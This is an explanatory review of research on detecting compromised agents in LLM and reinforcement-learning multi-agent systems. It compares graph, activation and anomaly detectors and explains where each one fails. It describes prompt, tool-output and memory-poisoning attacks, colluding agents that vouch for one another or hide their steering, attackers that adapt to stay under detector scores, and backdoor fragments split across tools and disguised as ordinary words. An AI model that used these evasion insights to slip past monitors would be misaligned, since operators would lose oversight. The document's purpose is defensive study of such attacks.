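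### Results on planted attacks

Pan and colleagues tested all three graph detectors on the same six sets of attacks, using GPT-4o mini for the agents. The attackers received malicious prompts, harmful instructions hidden in tool outputs, or false passages in their memories. The table shows AUROC averaged over four team layouts: chain, tree, star and random.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (trained on attacks) | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
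|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, commonsense questions (CSQA) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Prompts, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Prompts, school maths (GSM8K) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Tools (InjecAgent) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Memory, false passages (PoisonRAG) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Memory, commonsense questions (CSQA) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

XG-Guard comes close to the supervised detector without training on labelled attacks. In the star layout, with false passages in the attackers' memories, it cut the share of agents giving malicious or incorrect answers after three rounds from 24% to 2%, while BlindGuard cut it to 10%.

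The detectors were in effect given the number of attackers, because every team in the tests had exactly three and BlindGuard and XG-Guard always flagged the three most suspicious agents. Each attacker they missed therefore meant an honest agent was accused, and in a team with no attackers they would accuse three honest agents. Most of the published scores are consistent with an AUROC calculated over 60 conversations among eight agents, using the final flags instead of the full ranking. If so, an AUROC of 0.80 means that the detector caught 75% of attackers and accused 15% of honest agents.

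Miao and colleagues also tried BlindGuard with a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. Against prompt injection, this worked about as well in three of the four layouts. Against memory attacks, it was clearly worse in two. The share of bad answers was 15% instead of 9% in random layouts, and 16% instead of 9% in star layouts.

BlindGuard also worked in larger teams. In tests with false passages in memory, it reduced bad answers after three rounds from 30% to 6% in teams of 20, and from 21% to 4% in teams of 50.

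In another test, attackers imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84, much the same as before. Miao and colleagues also had one attacker write something irrelevant to distract the detector from the other attackers, and BlindGuard still limited the damage. But this test was fairly easy, because BlindGuard could flag three agents and there were only three attackers, so flagging the decoy still left enough flags for the other two.

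Another research group got less consistent results. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared BlindGuard and XG-Guard with their own detector. On memory attacks with commonsense questions, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.88 and BlindGuard 0.79, close to the earlier results. On PoisonRAG, BlindGuard fell to 0.59 and XG-Guard to 0.40, which means XG-Guard ranked honest agents as more suspicious than attackers more often than not.

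G-Safeguard also did badly when Yu and colleagues used the supplied version, which was trained on tool attacks. It scored 0.33 and 0.29 on the two kinds of memory attack, but 0.84 and 0.92 after retraining on suitable examples. Its design can evidently detect these attackers, but training on one kind of attack doesn't reliably carry over to another.

### AcMAS: comparing activations with a clean record

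Xu, Tan and colleagues argue in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) that an attack can corrupt an agent's reasoning while its messages still look ordinary. Their detector, AcMAS, therefore examines activations. It compares each agent with a record of normal behaviour, so it doesn't need a graph of who talks to whom.

AcMAS first collects activations from runs known to be free of attacks. For each reply, it takes the activations in the model's final layer at the last token, which depend on everything the model has read and written up to that point. It rescales each list of activations to a length of 1 and averages the lists to get a reference, μ. It then measures how far a new reply's activations, h, point away from the reference:

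δ = 1 − cosine similarity between h and μ

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. AcMAS flags an agent if δ is above 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28°.

Suppose each agent has only two activations and the reference is (1, 0). An agent with activations (12, 5) has a cosine similarity of 12/13, or 0.92, so δ is 0.08 and AcMAS does not flag it. An agent with (4, 3) has a similarity of 4/5, so δ is 0.2 and AcMAS flags it. Doubling its activations to (8, 6) would not change δ, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

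Setting the threshold requires examples of attacks, although building the reference does not. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a set of agents they had labelled as normal or compromised. The best threshold varied only from 0.10 to 0.14 across five kinds of attack, so a designer might not need examples of every kind.

AcMAS handles the reference differently depending on how the team works. In a synchronous team, where all agents reply in rounds, it updates the reference after each round:

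new reference = 0.7 × old reference + 0.3 × average of unflagged agents

In an asynchronous team, agents act whenever a task reaches them, so there are no rounds. AcMAS then keeps the original reference throughout.

### Why the graph detectors did worse without rounds

Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on prompt, tool and memory attacks, with up to 40% of agents compromised. The table shows average F1.

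| Detector | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Xu and colleagues report scores of 0.94 for AcMAS and 0.72 for the graph detectors in synchronous teams, and 0.93 and 0.38 in asynchronous teams. The two comparisons use different baselines. The 0.72 is for G-Safeguard alone, while the 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Using G-Safeguard for both reduces the asynchronous gap from 0.55 to 0.50, which is still very large.

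Xu and colleagues attribute this to timing. In a synchronous team, each round produces a complete graph with one new reply from every agent. In an asynchronous team, one agent may have replied five times while another is still waiting for work, so a graph of the conversation mixes new messages with old ones. A GNN trained on complete rounds has had no training on such graphs. AcMAS checks each reply separately, so its results don't depend on when the other agents last replied.

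Different roles may also explain part of the gap. The synchronous agents typically shared one prompt, whereas the asynchronous ones had specialised jobs such as coordinator, worker and reviewer. When agents have different jobs, their honest messages can look like outliers. The experiment changed timing and roles together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The graph detectors' results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.3, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for AcMAS. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents.

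### What the activations reveal

Activations reflect everything a model has read, including its instructions and its task. In Xu and colleagues' example of a memory attack, honest agents were prompted to answer the question and discuss it with others, while attackers were prompted to answer from the supplied passages and convince the others. AcMAS may have detected the different prompt and the extra passages as much as any corrupted reasoning. It would still be useful for catching a hidden prompt, but it may not work as well on an agent that goes wrong under its normal instructions.

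Reading an attack is also different from obeying it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect. The classifiers detected whether a model had encountered injected instructions, with an AUROC above 0.90 even for attacks that were not in their training data. Models often remained vulnerable even though their activations contained this signal. A detector that relies on the signal could also raise a false alarm by flagging an honest agent that read a malicious instruction and ignored it.

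AcMAS can raise false alarms when the agents' task changes. Xu and colleagues built a reference from 100 clean runs on commonsense questions and then gave the agents tasks that involved tools. AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Adding 100 clean runs of the new task to the reference didn't help, because the old runs still made up half of it. The false alarm rate fell to 16% with 200 new runs and to 7% with 300. Discarding the old reference and building a new one takes only 50 to 100 runs.

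### What AcMAS needs in order to work

AcMAS needs access to activations, which companies that sell models as an online service generally don't provide. Xu and colleagues argue that this is less limiting than it seems, because many organisations run their most sensitive tasks on open-weight models on their own computers. A trusted operator has to run the models, as with CP-WBFT's hidden-level probe, because an attacker could otherwise submit false activations.

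Only a modest number of clean runs is needed, since performance levelled off at about 50, but someone has to establish that none of them included an attacker.

Each type of model also needs its own reference, because two models may have different numbers of activations, and activations at the same position can mean different things. AcMAS used four open-weight models, with a separate reference for each. In every test, all the agents in a team used the same model, and Xu and colleagues leave mixed teams for future work.

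In synchronous teams, missed attackers can shift the reference because AcMAS includes every unflagged agent in the update. Suppose we treat the distances as angles, the honest agents don't change, and a share f of the unflagged agents are attackers that stay just inside the threshold T. The reference then settles at this distance from the honest agents:

shift = fT / (1 − f)

With T at 28°, the reference shifts by about 3° if 10% of the unflagged agents are attackers and 19° if 40% are. If half are attackers, the shift reaches 28°, and any further shift would make AcMAS flag the honest agents. The 0.7 in the update formula slows the shift but doesn't reduce its final size. Attackers that also influence honest agents through their messages could move the reference further.

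Xu and colleagues acknowledge that gradual attacks are an unsolved problem. They suggest letting only agents classified as normal affect the reference, but the update formula already does this, and this restriction can't exclude an attacker the detector has missed. Keeping a copy of the original reference and checking how far the current one has moved from it would be a better safeguard.

Designers could also stop updating the reference. In one synchronous test, that reduced F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. But on the same questions, AcMAS achieved 0.93 in asynchronous teams with a fixed reference, so it isn't clear that updating is worth the risk. A colluding majority also can't change a fixed reference. With updating, AcMAS kept its F1 above 0.90 until half the agents were compromised, then became less accurate as the reference deteriorated.

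### Correcting suspects or isolating them

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard isolate the agents they flag. AcMAS instead tries to correct them by moving their activations towards the reference and having the model write the reply again:

corrected activations = h + λ(μ − h)

The strength of the correction, λ, rises from 0 at the detection threshold to 1 when δ reaches 0.35. The agent in the two-number example has a δ of 0.2, so λ is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, and AcMAS moves the agent's activations about a third of the way to the reference. If they start at (0.8, 0.6), they end at about (0.87, 0.39), and δ falls to 0.09, below the threshold.

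Teams under attack completed 97% of their tasks with AcMAS, compared with 83% with G-Safeguard. But "completed" means only that the team produced a final output, whether or not it was correct. Accuracy is more informative:

| | Commonsense questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 82.8% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| BlindGuard, isolation | 73.5% | 58.1% |
| G-Safeguard, isolation | 78.9% | 63.9% |
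| AcMAS, correction | 98.6% | 81.3% |

AcMAS was also much better at finding the attackers, so these figures combine two differences. Xu and colleagues separated them in a test on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, where each of five agents had its own job. With AcMAS as the detector in both cases, the completion rate was 98% with correction and 68% with isolation. Most of the benefit in that test came from keeping the agents in the team.

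One of their examples shows why isolating an agent can harm such teams. Three agents have to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One identifies Tolkien, another looks up his birthplace and a third works out which country it is in. An attacker has planted a false record that Tolkien was born in England. If the system isolates the agent that looks up the birthplace, the third agent has no birthplace to work from. If the system corrects the agent instead, the team correctly answers South Africa.

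The source of the right answer is harder to explain. The reference is an average over many tasks and contains nothing about Tolkien, so correction can't supply his birthplace. The model probably learned that fact in training, and correction may make it rely less on the false record. This wouldn't recover a figure that appears only in a company filing an attacker has altered. When λ is 1, the formula replaces the agent's activations with the reference, which is the same for every question. The results suggest that the corrected agents could still answer, but the formula alone doesn't explain how.

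Correction does less harm than isolation when the detector flags an honest agent by mistake. An honest agent just over the threshold has a λ close to 0, so correction should hardly change its reply, whereas isolation removes its contribution however narrowly it crossed the threshold. Rewriting the reply adds about 0.2 seconds. Designers who use correction can therefore accept more false alarms to catch more attackers.

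Correction is most suitable for honest agents that an attacker has misled. *INFA-Guard* (2026) separates these "infected" agents from the original attackers. In its experiments, stopping only the original attackers, rather than treating both groups, increased the attacks' success after three rounds by 11% for memory attacks and 30% for tool attacks. If a hostile operator controls an agent's model, though, nobody else can correct its activations, and the team has to isolate the agent.

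Yu and colleagues offer a compromise that doesn't need access to activations. Their detector blocks a suspicious answer, lets the agent rewrite it once, and releases the new version only if it passes a second check. In a live test with instructions hidden in tool outputs, the whole system cut the attacks' success rate by 43% with little loss of useful work. But an attacker could use the second chance to find wording that the detector accepts.

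## Fusing two signals in a simulated traffic network: BARD-MARL

XG-Guard's two scores come from the same text, so they are likely to be wrong in the same cases. Murimi (2026) combined two less closely related signals in BARD-MARL, a detector for networks of traffic lights that learn to coordinate. One signal describes how each light behaves, and the other comes from the mechanism that selects which neighbours' information a light uses. Murimi also tested each signal alone, so we can see how much combining them helped or hurt.

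### Lights that learn whom to listen to

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from observations. In Murimi's experiments, each agent controls one junction in SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles. The junctions form square grids, with 25 or 100 junctions in each.

The lights use BayesG, a method that Duan, Lu and Xuan developed to reduce congestion in *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In their own test on a 25-junction grid, each light chose a signal setting every five seconds for a simulated hour. Sensors in the road measured queues, vehicle density and waiting times, and the reward was higher when fewer vehicles were standing still.

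Each light can also use information from neighbouring junctions, including their observations, their likely actions and a summary of their recent history. Some of this is irrelevant, so BayesG learns a mask that switches each neighbour's information on or off. A neighbour with a probability of 0.9 is switched on about nine times out of ten. Training favours masks that improve the traffic and penalises probabilities that move away from a preset value.

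Murimi made 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents Byzantine, using four attacks. Observation flips and random noise corrupt the information that enters an agent's policy. In a fixed-action attack, the agent repeats one action, and in a coordinated attack, the Byzantine agents act together. BARD-MARL analyses the saved records after a run, so it doesn't intervene during the attack.

### A graph of behaviour and a measure of communication

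To describe behaviour, BARD-MARL first sorts all the agents' observations into eight groups of similar situations. It then builds a graph for each agent. The nodes are the eight groups, and the edges are the agent's transitions between them, labelled with its actions.

Suppose one situation is a long north-south queue and another is short queues everywhere. An honest light that turns north-south traffic green will often move from the first situation to the second. A light stuck on east-west green will tend to stay in the first, and every edge in its graph will have the same action. BARD-MARL converts each graph into a list of numbers that describe its structure and the agent's behaviour. Some come from the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that captures how well the parts of the graph are connected.

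The communication signal measures how far the mask probabilities are from the preset value, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one link with probability q and preset value λ, this is:

KL = q ln(q/λ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − λ))

If λ is 0.5, a link with a probability of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.02, while links with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both have a divergence of 0.37. With this λ, the divergence shows how far a link's probability is from 0.5, but not whether the policy is more likely to use the link or ignore it.

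The mask may also fail to detect sabotage, because BayesG trains it to improve traffic. Duan and colleagues examined one moment on the 25-junction grid and found that lights upstream of a traffic jam coordinated more strongly with the congested area. An honest light can therefore have unusual mask probabilities because of where the traffic is.

### How Isolation Forest finds outliers

BARD-MARL uses Isolation Forest, a method that Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, to look for unusual agents. The method measures how easily random cuts can separate a point from the others, rather than how far the point is from a normal value, as a z-score does.

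The algorithm, which *RIFT* (2026) sets out formally, builds many trees, each from a random sample of the data. At each step, it picks a feature at random, picks a random value between the lowest and highest in the group, and splits the group there. It stops when every point is alone, when the remaining points are identical, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. A point's score is:

score = 2^(−average number of splits / c(n))

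Here n is the sample size and c(n) is the average number of splits for a random tree of that size. Scores close to 1 indicate outliers, while points scoring below 0.5 are usually normal.

Suppose four agents have values of 10, 11, 12 and 30 on a single feature. The first split falls between 10 and 30, so it has a 90% chance of landing between 12 and 30 and isolating the agent at 30. On average, it takes 1.10 splits to isolate that agent and 2.95 to isolate the one at 11. With c(4) equal to 2.17, their scores are 0.70 and 0.39.

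The direction of the difference doesn't matter, so an agent at −8 would have the same score as the one at 30. Outliers that resemble one another are harder to find, because the algorithm has to separate them from each other as well as from the rest.

### Adding scores or pooling features

Murimi tested two ways of combining the signals. V1 runs Isolation Forest on the behaviour features and adds the result to the communication score, with equal weight. V2 puts each agent's behaviour and communication features into one list and runs a single Isolation Forest on the combined lists.

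V1 depends on both scores being higher for Byzantine agents than for honest ones. Suppose a Byzantine agent scores 0.8 on behaviour and 0.2 on communication, while an honest agent scores 0.5 and 0.6. Behaviour alone ranks them correctly, but the totals are 1.0 and 1.1, so V1 ranks the honest agent as more suspicious.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the three Byzantine shares. The z-score method tests agents' observations. Message consistency is another simple baseline, which Murimi tested only where the necessary data were available.

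| Agents | Method | Observation flip | Random noise | Fixed action | Coordinated | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | V1 | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| 25 | V2 | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 | 0.581 |
| 25 | Behaviour alone | 0.589 | 0.541 | 0.584 | 0.602 | 0.579 |
| 25 | Communication alone | 0.719 | 0.538 | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.467 |
| 25 | Z-score | 0.620 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.380 | 0.462 |
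| 25 | Message consistency | 0.736 | not tested | 0.551 | 0.608 | 0.632 |
| 100 | V1 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 | 0.566 |
| 100 | V2 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 | 0.727 |
| 100 | Behaviour alone | 0.503 | 0.524 | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.701 |
| 100 | Communication alone | 0.331 | 0.348 | 0.340 | 0.341 | 0.340 |
| 100 | Z-score | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.663 |

### When the second signal did harm

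With 25 agents, V1's AUROC averaged 0.510, worse than the 0.579 for behaviour alone. V1 beat both of its component signals against observation flips, where each signal ranked Byzantine agents above honest ones more often than not. This was the only one of the eight combinations of grid and attack in which it beat both. Against fixed actions, the communication signal scored 0.289, so it ranked the honest agent as more suspicious in 71% of pairs. Adding it to the behaviour signal reduced the AUROC from 0.584 to 0.364.

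A ranking that is usually wrong is still informative because it can be reversed. Reversing the communication ranking for fixed actions would raise its score from 0.289 to 0.711, but it is hard to know when to do this. With 25 agents, the ranking was usually correct for observation flips and wrong for fixed actions. With 100 agents, it was usually wrong for all four attacks, and its score for observation flips fell from 0.719 to 0.331. A designer who chose the direction from the observation-flip results on the smaller grid would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the larger grid.

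Murimi suggests that behaviour can be more informative than communication when coordinated agents act confidently. This explanation is consistent with the KL divergence, which can measure how confident the policy is without measuring whether its decision is sound. It doesn't fully explain why the direction changed with grid size.

### When pooling the features helped

With 100 agents, V2 averaged 0.727, compared with 0.701 for behaviour alone, and scored higher on all four attacks, even though the communication signal alone scored only 0.340. Isolation Forest may still be able to use that signal because it detects unusual values in either direction. The weight V2 gives communication also depends on its share of the features, rather than automatically being half. If one feature in ten came from communication, about one split in ten would use it.

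The gain from adding communication is modest, though. It was largest for observation flips, where the AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.571, but the simple z-score method reached 0.628 without either of BARD-MARL's signals. The z-score method also did better against random noise. On fixed-action and coordinated attacks, where BARD-MARL was strongest, the AUROC rose by only about 0.01.

With 25 agents, V2 scored 0.002 higher than behaviour alone. That lead is too small to matter, since random flagging scored 0.523 on the same grid, 0.023 above its expected 0.5. Message consistency did slightly better than V2, averaging 0.632 to V2's 0.612 on the only three attacks its average covers. On the smaller grid, no method did much better than chance against random noise, and the best score was 0.541.

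Ranking agents by lowest reward scored exactly 0.500 on both grids and under every attack. Ties would produce that score, for example if every agent had the same recorded reward, so it is poor evidence that rewards are uninformative.

Most methods found fixed-action and coordinated attackers much more easily among 100 agents than among 25. This may be because the agents in the larger network were more alike, though Murimi didn't test this explanation. Junctions on the edge of a grid have fewer neighbours than those inside, and they make up 16 of the 25 junctions in a five-by-five grid but only 36 of the 100 in a ten-by-ten grid. An honest corner light is less likely to look odd among many ordinary ones.

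### More Byzantine agents are harder to spot

Murimi highlights several strong results with 10% of the agents Byzantine. On the smaller grid, for example, behaviour alone reached an AUROC of 0.917 against coordinated attacks. But the average across the 10%, 20% and 30% settings was only 0.602, so the results for 20% and 30% must have averaged about 0.44, which is slightly worse than guessing.

The larger grid shows a milder version of this. With 10% Byzantine agents, V2 reached 0.982 against both fixed-action and coordinated attacks. Across the two higher shares, it averaged about 0.87 against fixed-action attacks and 0.84 against coordinated ones. Isolation Forest would be expected to weaken in this way if the attackers resemble one another, because 30 lights that behave in the same strange way start to look like a second kind of normal light, whereas ten are still a small cluster.

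The results from 25 agents are also unstable, because ten per cent of 25 is only two or three attackers. If there are two, moving one of them from the top of the suspicion ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about half. Murimi repeated the detector's calculations with five random seeds, which helps with the randomness in building the trees, but the number of attackers is still small.

### What an AUROC of 0.982 means for the agents

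In the fixed-action test with ten Byzantine agents among 100, V2 had an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 of 0.76. This AUROC means that V2 correctly ranked about 884 of the 900 pairs of one Byzantine and one honest agent.

Murimi had the detector flag ten agents, the actual number of Byzantine agents. As in the BlindGuard tests, each miss therefore meant a false accusation, so precision, detection rate and F1 are equal. An F1 of 0.76 means that V2 caught about 7.6 attackers per run and accused 2.4 honest agents. Almost a quarter of its accusations were false, despite its nearly perfect AUROC. In the coordinated test, the F1 was 0.78, so it caught about 7.8 attackers and accused 2.2 honest agents.

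The best results on the smaller grid are much less useful. V1 had an F1 of 0.50 against observation flips with 10% Byzantine agents, which means it wrongly flagged roughly one honest agent for each Byzantine agent it caught.

### Not knowing how many agents are Byzantine

A real monitor would not be given the number of Byzantine agents. The table shows the best results it could achieve by flagging a fixed share of 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, if it ranked every Byzantine agent above every honest one.

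| Assumed Byzantine share | Attackers caught | Honest agents accused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The AUROC would be 1 in every row, so knowing the true share affects Murimi's F1 results but not the AUROC. Murimi acknowledges this and leaves choosing a threshold for real use to future work.

A monitor could try to estimate the share of anomalies from the data. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) presents a method that scores every point with ten outlier detectors, groups points with similar scores, and estimates which groups are anomalous. On 22 datasets, its estimates were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and using them instead of the true share reduced F1 by about 12%, the smallest reduction among the 22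 methods compared. In a quarter of cases, the estimate gave a higher F1 than the true share, because the detector ranked points imperfectly and a slightly wrong cut-off happened to work better.

These results suggest that estimating the share can work tolerably well, but traffic networks would be a difficult case. Perini and colleagues assume that no more than 25% of points are anomalies, so their method couldn't give the right answer in Murimi's tests with 30% Byzantine agents. The user also has to set the probability that there are no anomalies, or accept the default of 1%. If a network is usually healthy, whether it has any anomalies is one of the main things its operator would want to learn from the monitor.

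### Honest lights caught in someone else's jam

Honest agents near a Byzantine one may be falsely accused more often than others. A long queue caused by a Byzantine light can spread to the next junction, where an honest light then faces unusual traffic and responds in unusual ways. This changes the honest light's graph of situations and actions even though its policy is working as intended.

Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied this problem in a navigation task and the video game StarCraft II. They attacked one agent in each run, and their detector flagged the first agent whose policy became unusually sensitive to small changes in its observations. It identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of runs. In one failure, they attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the detector flagged agent 1 first,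 at step 7. Agent 3 showed comparatively little disturbance.

Shefin and colleagues then added a second stage that traces the disturbance back to its source. It uses the critic, the part of the learning system that estimates how good a situation is, to calculate how strongly each agent's actions affect the others. The detector sometimes flagged an agent affected by the attack instead of the attack's source, and the second stage corrected 40% to 71% of these mistakes. Overall accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 99.4%.

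The method assumes a single source of trouble, so it wouldn't apply to most of Murimi's tests. But a traffic monitor could use the same idea and check whether a suspicious light is downstream of another suspicious light before flagging it. BARD-MARL's Isolation Forest doesn't check this because it treats each agent as a separate list of numbers.

### Cutting off the suspects

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links of flagged agents, with 10% of the agents Byzantine. This improved results in some conditions but did not meet Murimi's preset success criteria in all of them. In one random-noise condition, it did statistically significant harm. Murimi treats these results as preliminary and doesn't rely on them for the main conclusions.

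Cutting links is likely to go wrong when attackers use random noise, because BARD-MARL could barely distinguish those attackers from honest agents. Most of the links it cut would have belonged to honest lights. Duan and colleagues found that switching links off at random severely worsened traffic in their tests on two other road networks, so lights that have learned to coordinate evidently need some of the information those links carry.

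Even correctly identifying a Byzantine light has limited value here. Cutting its links stops it from misleading its neighbours, but it still controls its own junction and can keep traffic waiting there. An operator would also need to replace its policy, perhaps with a fixed timetable. AcMAS could correct a suspect by changing its activations, but Murimi's experiments include no equivalent.

### Attackers that try to look normal

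None of Murimi's attackers adapted to the detector. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) tested attackers that did, using games where agents choose from a continuous range of actions.

In their method, each agent learns from thousands of normal runs to predict what other agents will do next. The prediction is a bell curve, and an action's score depends on how far the action is from the centre relative to the curve's width. The detector then applies a test called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how much the scores differ from their normal average and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The test subtracts a small allowance from the total at each step, without letting it fall below zero, so the effect of one odd action soon fades while the effects of a series of them accumulate.

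The adaptive attacker could see these scores. Kazari and colleagues trained it to reduce the team's reward while keeping the scores close to normal. The table shows the results for Pistonball, a game with ten agents. The AUROC here measures how well the detector distinguished attacked runs from normal ones.

| Attacker | Team's reward | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228.6 | not applicable |
| Tries only to do damage | 83.1 | 0.999 |
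| Adapts, first version | 95.5 | 0.907 |
| Adapts, second version | 139.3 | 0.876 |

The second adaptive attacker still did 61% as much damage as the one that did not try to hide. The detector still worked fairly well, but an attacker's chance of escaping rose from almost none to a reasonable one.

Kazari and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. In the game Tag, an attacker that chose actions at random did 91% as much damage as the strongest attacker but was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.843 instead of 0.993.

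BARD-MARL may be more vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, because its best results came from attacks that visibly changed the structure of behaviour. A light that always takes the same action produces a very odd graph, but one that followed its normal policy except to hold back traffic when queues were longest would produce a much more ordinary graph. Murimi's results also come from a single simulator and a single communication method, so it isn't known whether the same features would identify even simple attackers in other kinds of network.

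## Attacks divided among several agents

Several attackers can divide the harm so that each agent's share looks like ordinary work. Suppose a company lets each of its purchasing agents approve payments of up to $1,000 without review, and four agents each approve $900 to the same supplier for one job. Each payment is within the limit, but the total is $3,600, which a manager should have reviewed. If honest agents often approve $900 payments too, a monitor that scores each agent separately can't tell these four from the honest ones.

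*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on any monitor that checks only one share at a time. The monitor's detection rate minus its false alarm rate can't exceed the total variation distance between attackers' shares and honest ones, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. If that distance is 0.05, a monitor that flags 10% of honest shares can catch at most 15% of attackers' shares. A more powerful classifier can't exceed this limit, but a monitor that adds up payments by supplier might, because it examines the shares together.

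### Colluders that vouch for one another

Colluders can also make one another look normal without the majority that the four in the warehouse had. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five in which two attackers endorsed each other's claims and questioned anyone who disagreed. Its monitor labels each message as support, questioning or information, and builds a graph of who supports whom. It then looks for groups whose members support one another heavily and question outsiders who dissent.

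Honest agents that have found the right answer may endorse one another just as colluding attackers do. If two attackers always endorse each other and three honest agents always endorse one another, both groups have the highest possible density of support. Each group also questions the other, so the graph shows two factions but not which one is lying.

Against this attack, the monitor alone had an accuracy of 63.4%. If accuracy means the share of agents labelled correctly, flagging nobody would have scored 60%. Tao and colleagues raised accuracy to 83.2% by giving suspects extra multiple-choice questions, chosen because malicious and honest agents had answered them differently in simulations. Because only suspects get these questions, this second stage can't find attackers the monitor missed, so most of the gain probably came from clearing honest agents it had wrongly suspected.

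Colluders can also avoid supporting one another in public. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents, some with private instructions to steer the vote towards the option the evidence didn't support. In 57% of 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even a classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts.

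### Watching a run as it unfolds

A monitor can instead examine everything the team has done so far. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied how soon such a monitor could detect a distributed backdoor. This attack splits a harmful program into fragments so that no agent ever holds all of it.

In one test system, a manager agent divides a task among three specialists, which use tools to look up information. The attacker controls some of the tools, each of which adds an encrypted fragment of a program to its normal output. The agents treat the fragments as noise and finish their work. Another component under the attacker's control then assembles the fragments and runs the program.

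Fernandez Arias and colleagues recorded 2,082 runs with five language models and two sets of tools, one for searching a database and the other for fetching weather, news and geographical data. The runs averaged 14 steps. After every step, the detector updates statistics computed from the tool outputs so far, such as how random the characters look. It raises an alarm the first time its estimate that the run is unsafe crosses a threshold.

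The detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left. It flagged 1.1% of runs that contained no fragments, but 27.6% of all runs labelled safe. The second rate is higher because Fernandez Arias and colleagues labelled a run unsafe only if the harmful program ran, so the safe runs included attacks that began but did not finish. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of these unfinished attacks.

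| Kind of run | Runs | Flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | 12 (1.1%) |
| Fragments, but the attack failed | 553 | 444 (80%) |
| Successful attack | 428 | 426 (99.5%) |

Whether those 444 alarms are mistakes depends on whether the operator wants to predict successful attacks or detect tampering. About 48% of all the alarms were for runs in which the attack succeeded, and about 99% were for runs that someone had tampered with. An operator would probably want to detect tampering, since an attack that failed once may succeed next time.

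The twelve remaining steps are useful only if the operator can stop the run and keep its data from reaching the component that assembles the program. Fernandez Arias and colleagues assume that a trusted part of the system can do this. The detector also almost never raised an alarm before the first fragment appeared, so it can't predict an attack.

### How much depended on surface cues

Encrypted text is easy to spot because it looks random and makes a tool's output longer. To see how much the detectors relied on these signs, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words. They retrained the detectors with and without information about output length, and also tested a simpler detector that looked at each step separately. The table shows how many successful attacks each detector caught with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of about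 1% on runs without fragments.

| Detector | Encrypted fragments | Fragments rewritten as words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run so far, with length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole run so far, without length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| One step at a time, with length | 100% | 77.8% |
| One step at a time, without length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

When the fragments were encrypted, one step was usually enough to detect the attack. The detector that read the whole run was therefore mostly detecting strange text, and it gained little from combining evidence across agents. Combining evidence helped only after the rewriting had disguised the text and the detector could no longer use the text's length. Even then, the detector missed more than half of the attacks.

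Each encrypted fragment differed visibly from normal output, so these attacks weren't the hardest case under Hu and Wang's limit. The rewritten fragments were closer to normal and detection fell, which is consistent with the limit. But Fernandez Arias and colleagues changed only the recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would have reacted to the rewritten text during a run.

The detector also transferred poorly between the two sets of tools. With encrypted fragments and no length information, its F1 was 0.886 when trained and tested on both sets together. When trained on the weather, news and geography tools and tested on the database, its F1 fell to zero. Its AUROC was 0.864, so it still ranked most attacked runs above safe ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new kind of text. A language model trained on the full text of the runs did better in this test, with an F1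 of 0.531.

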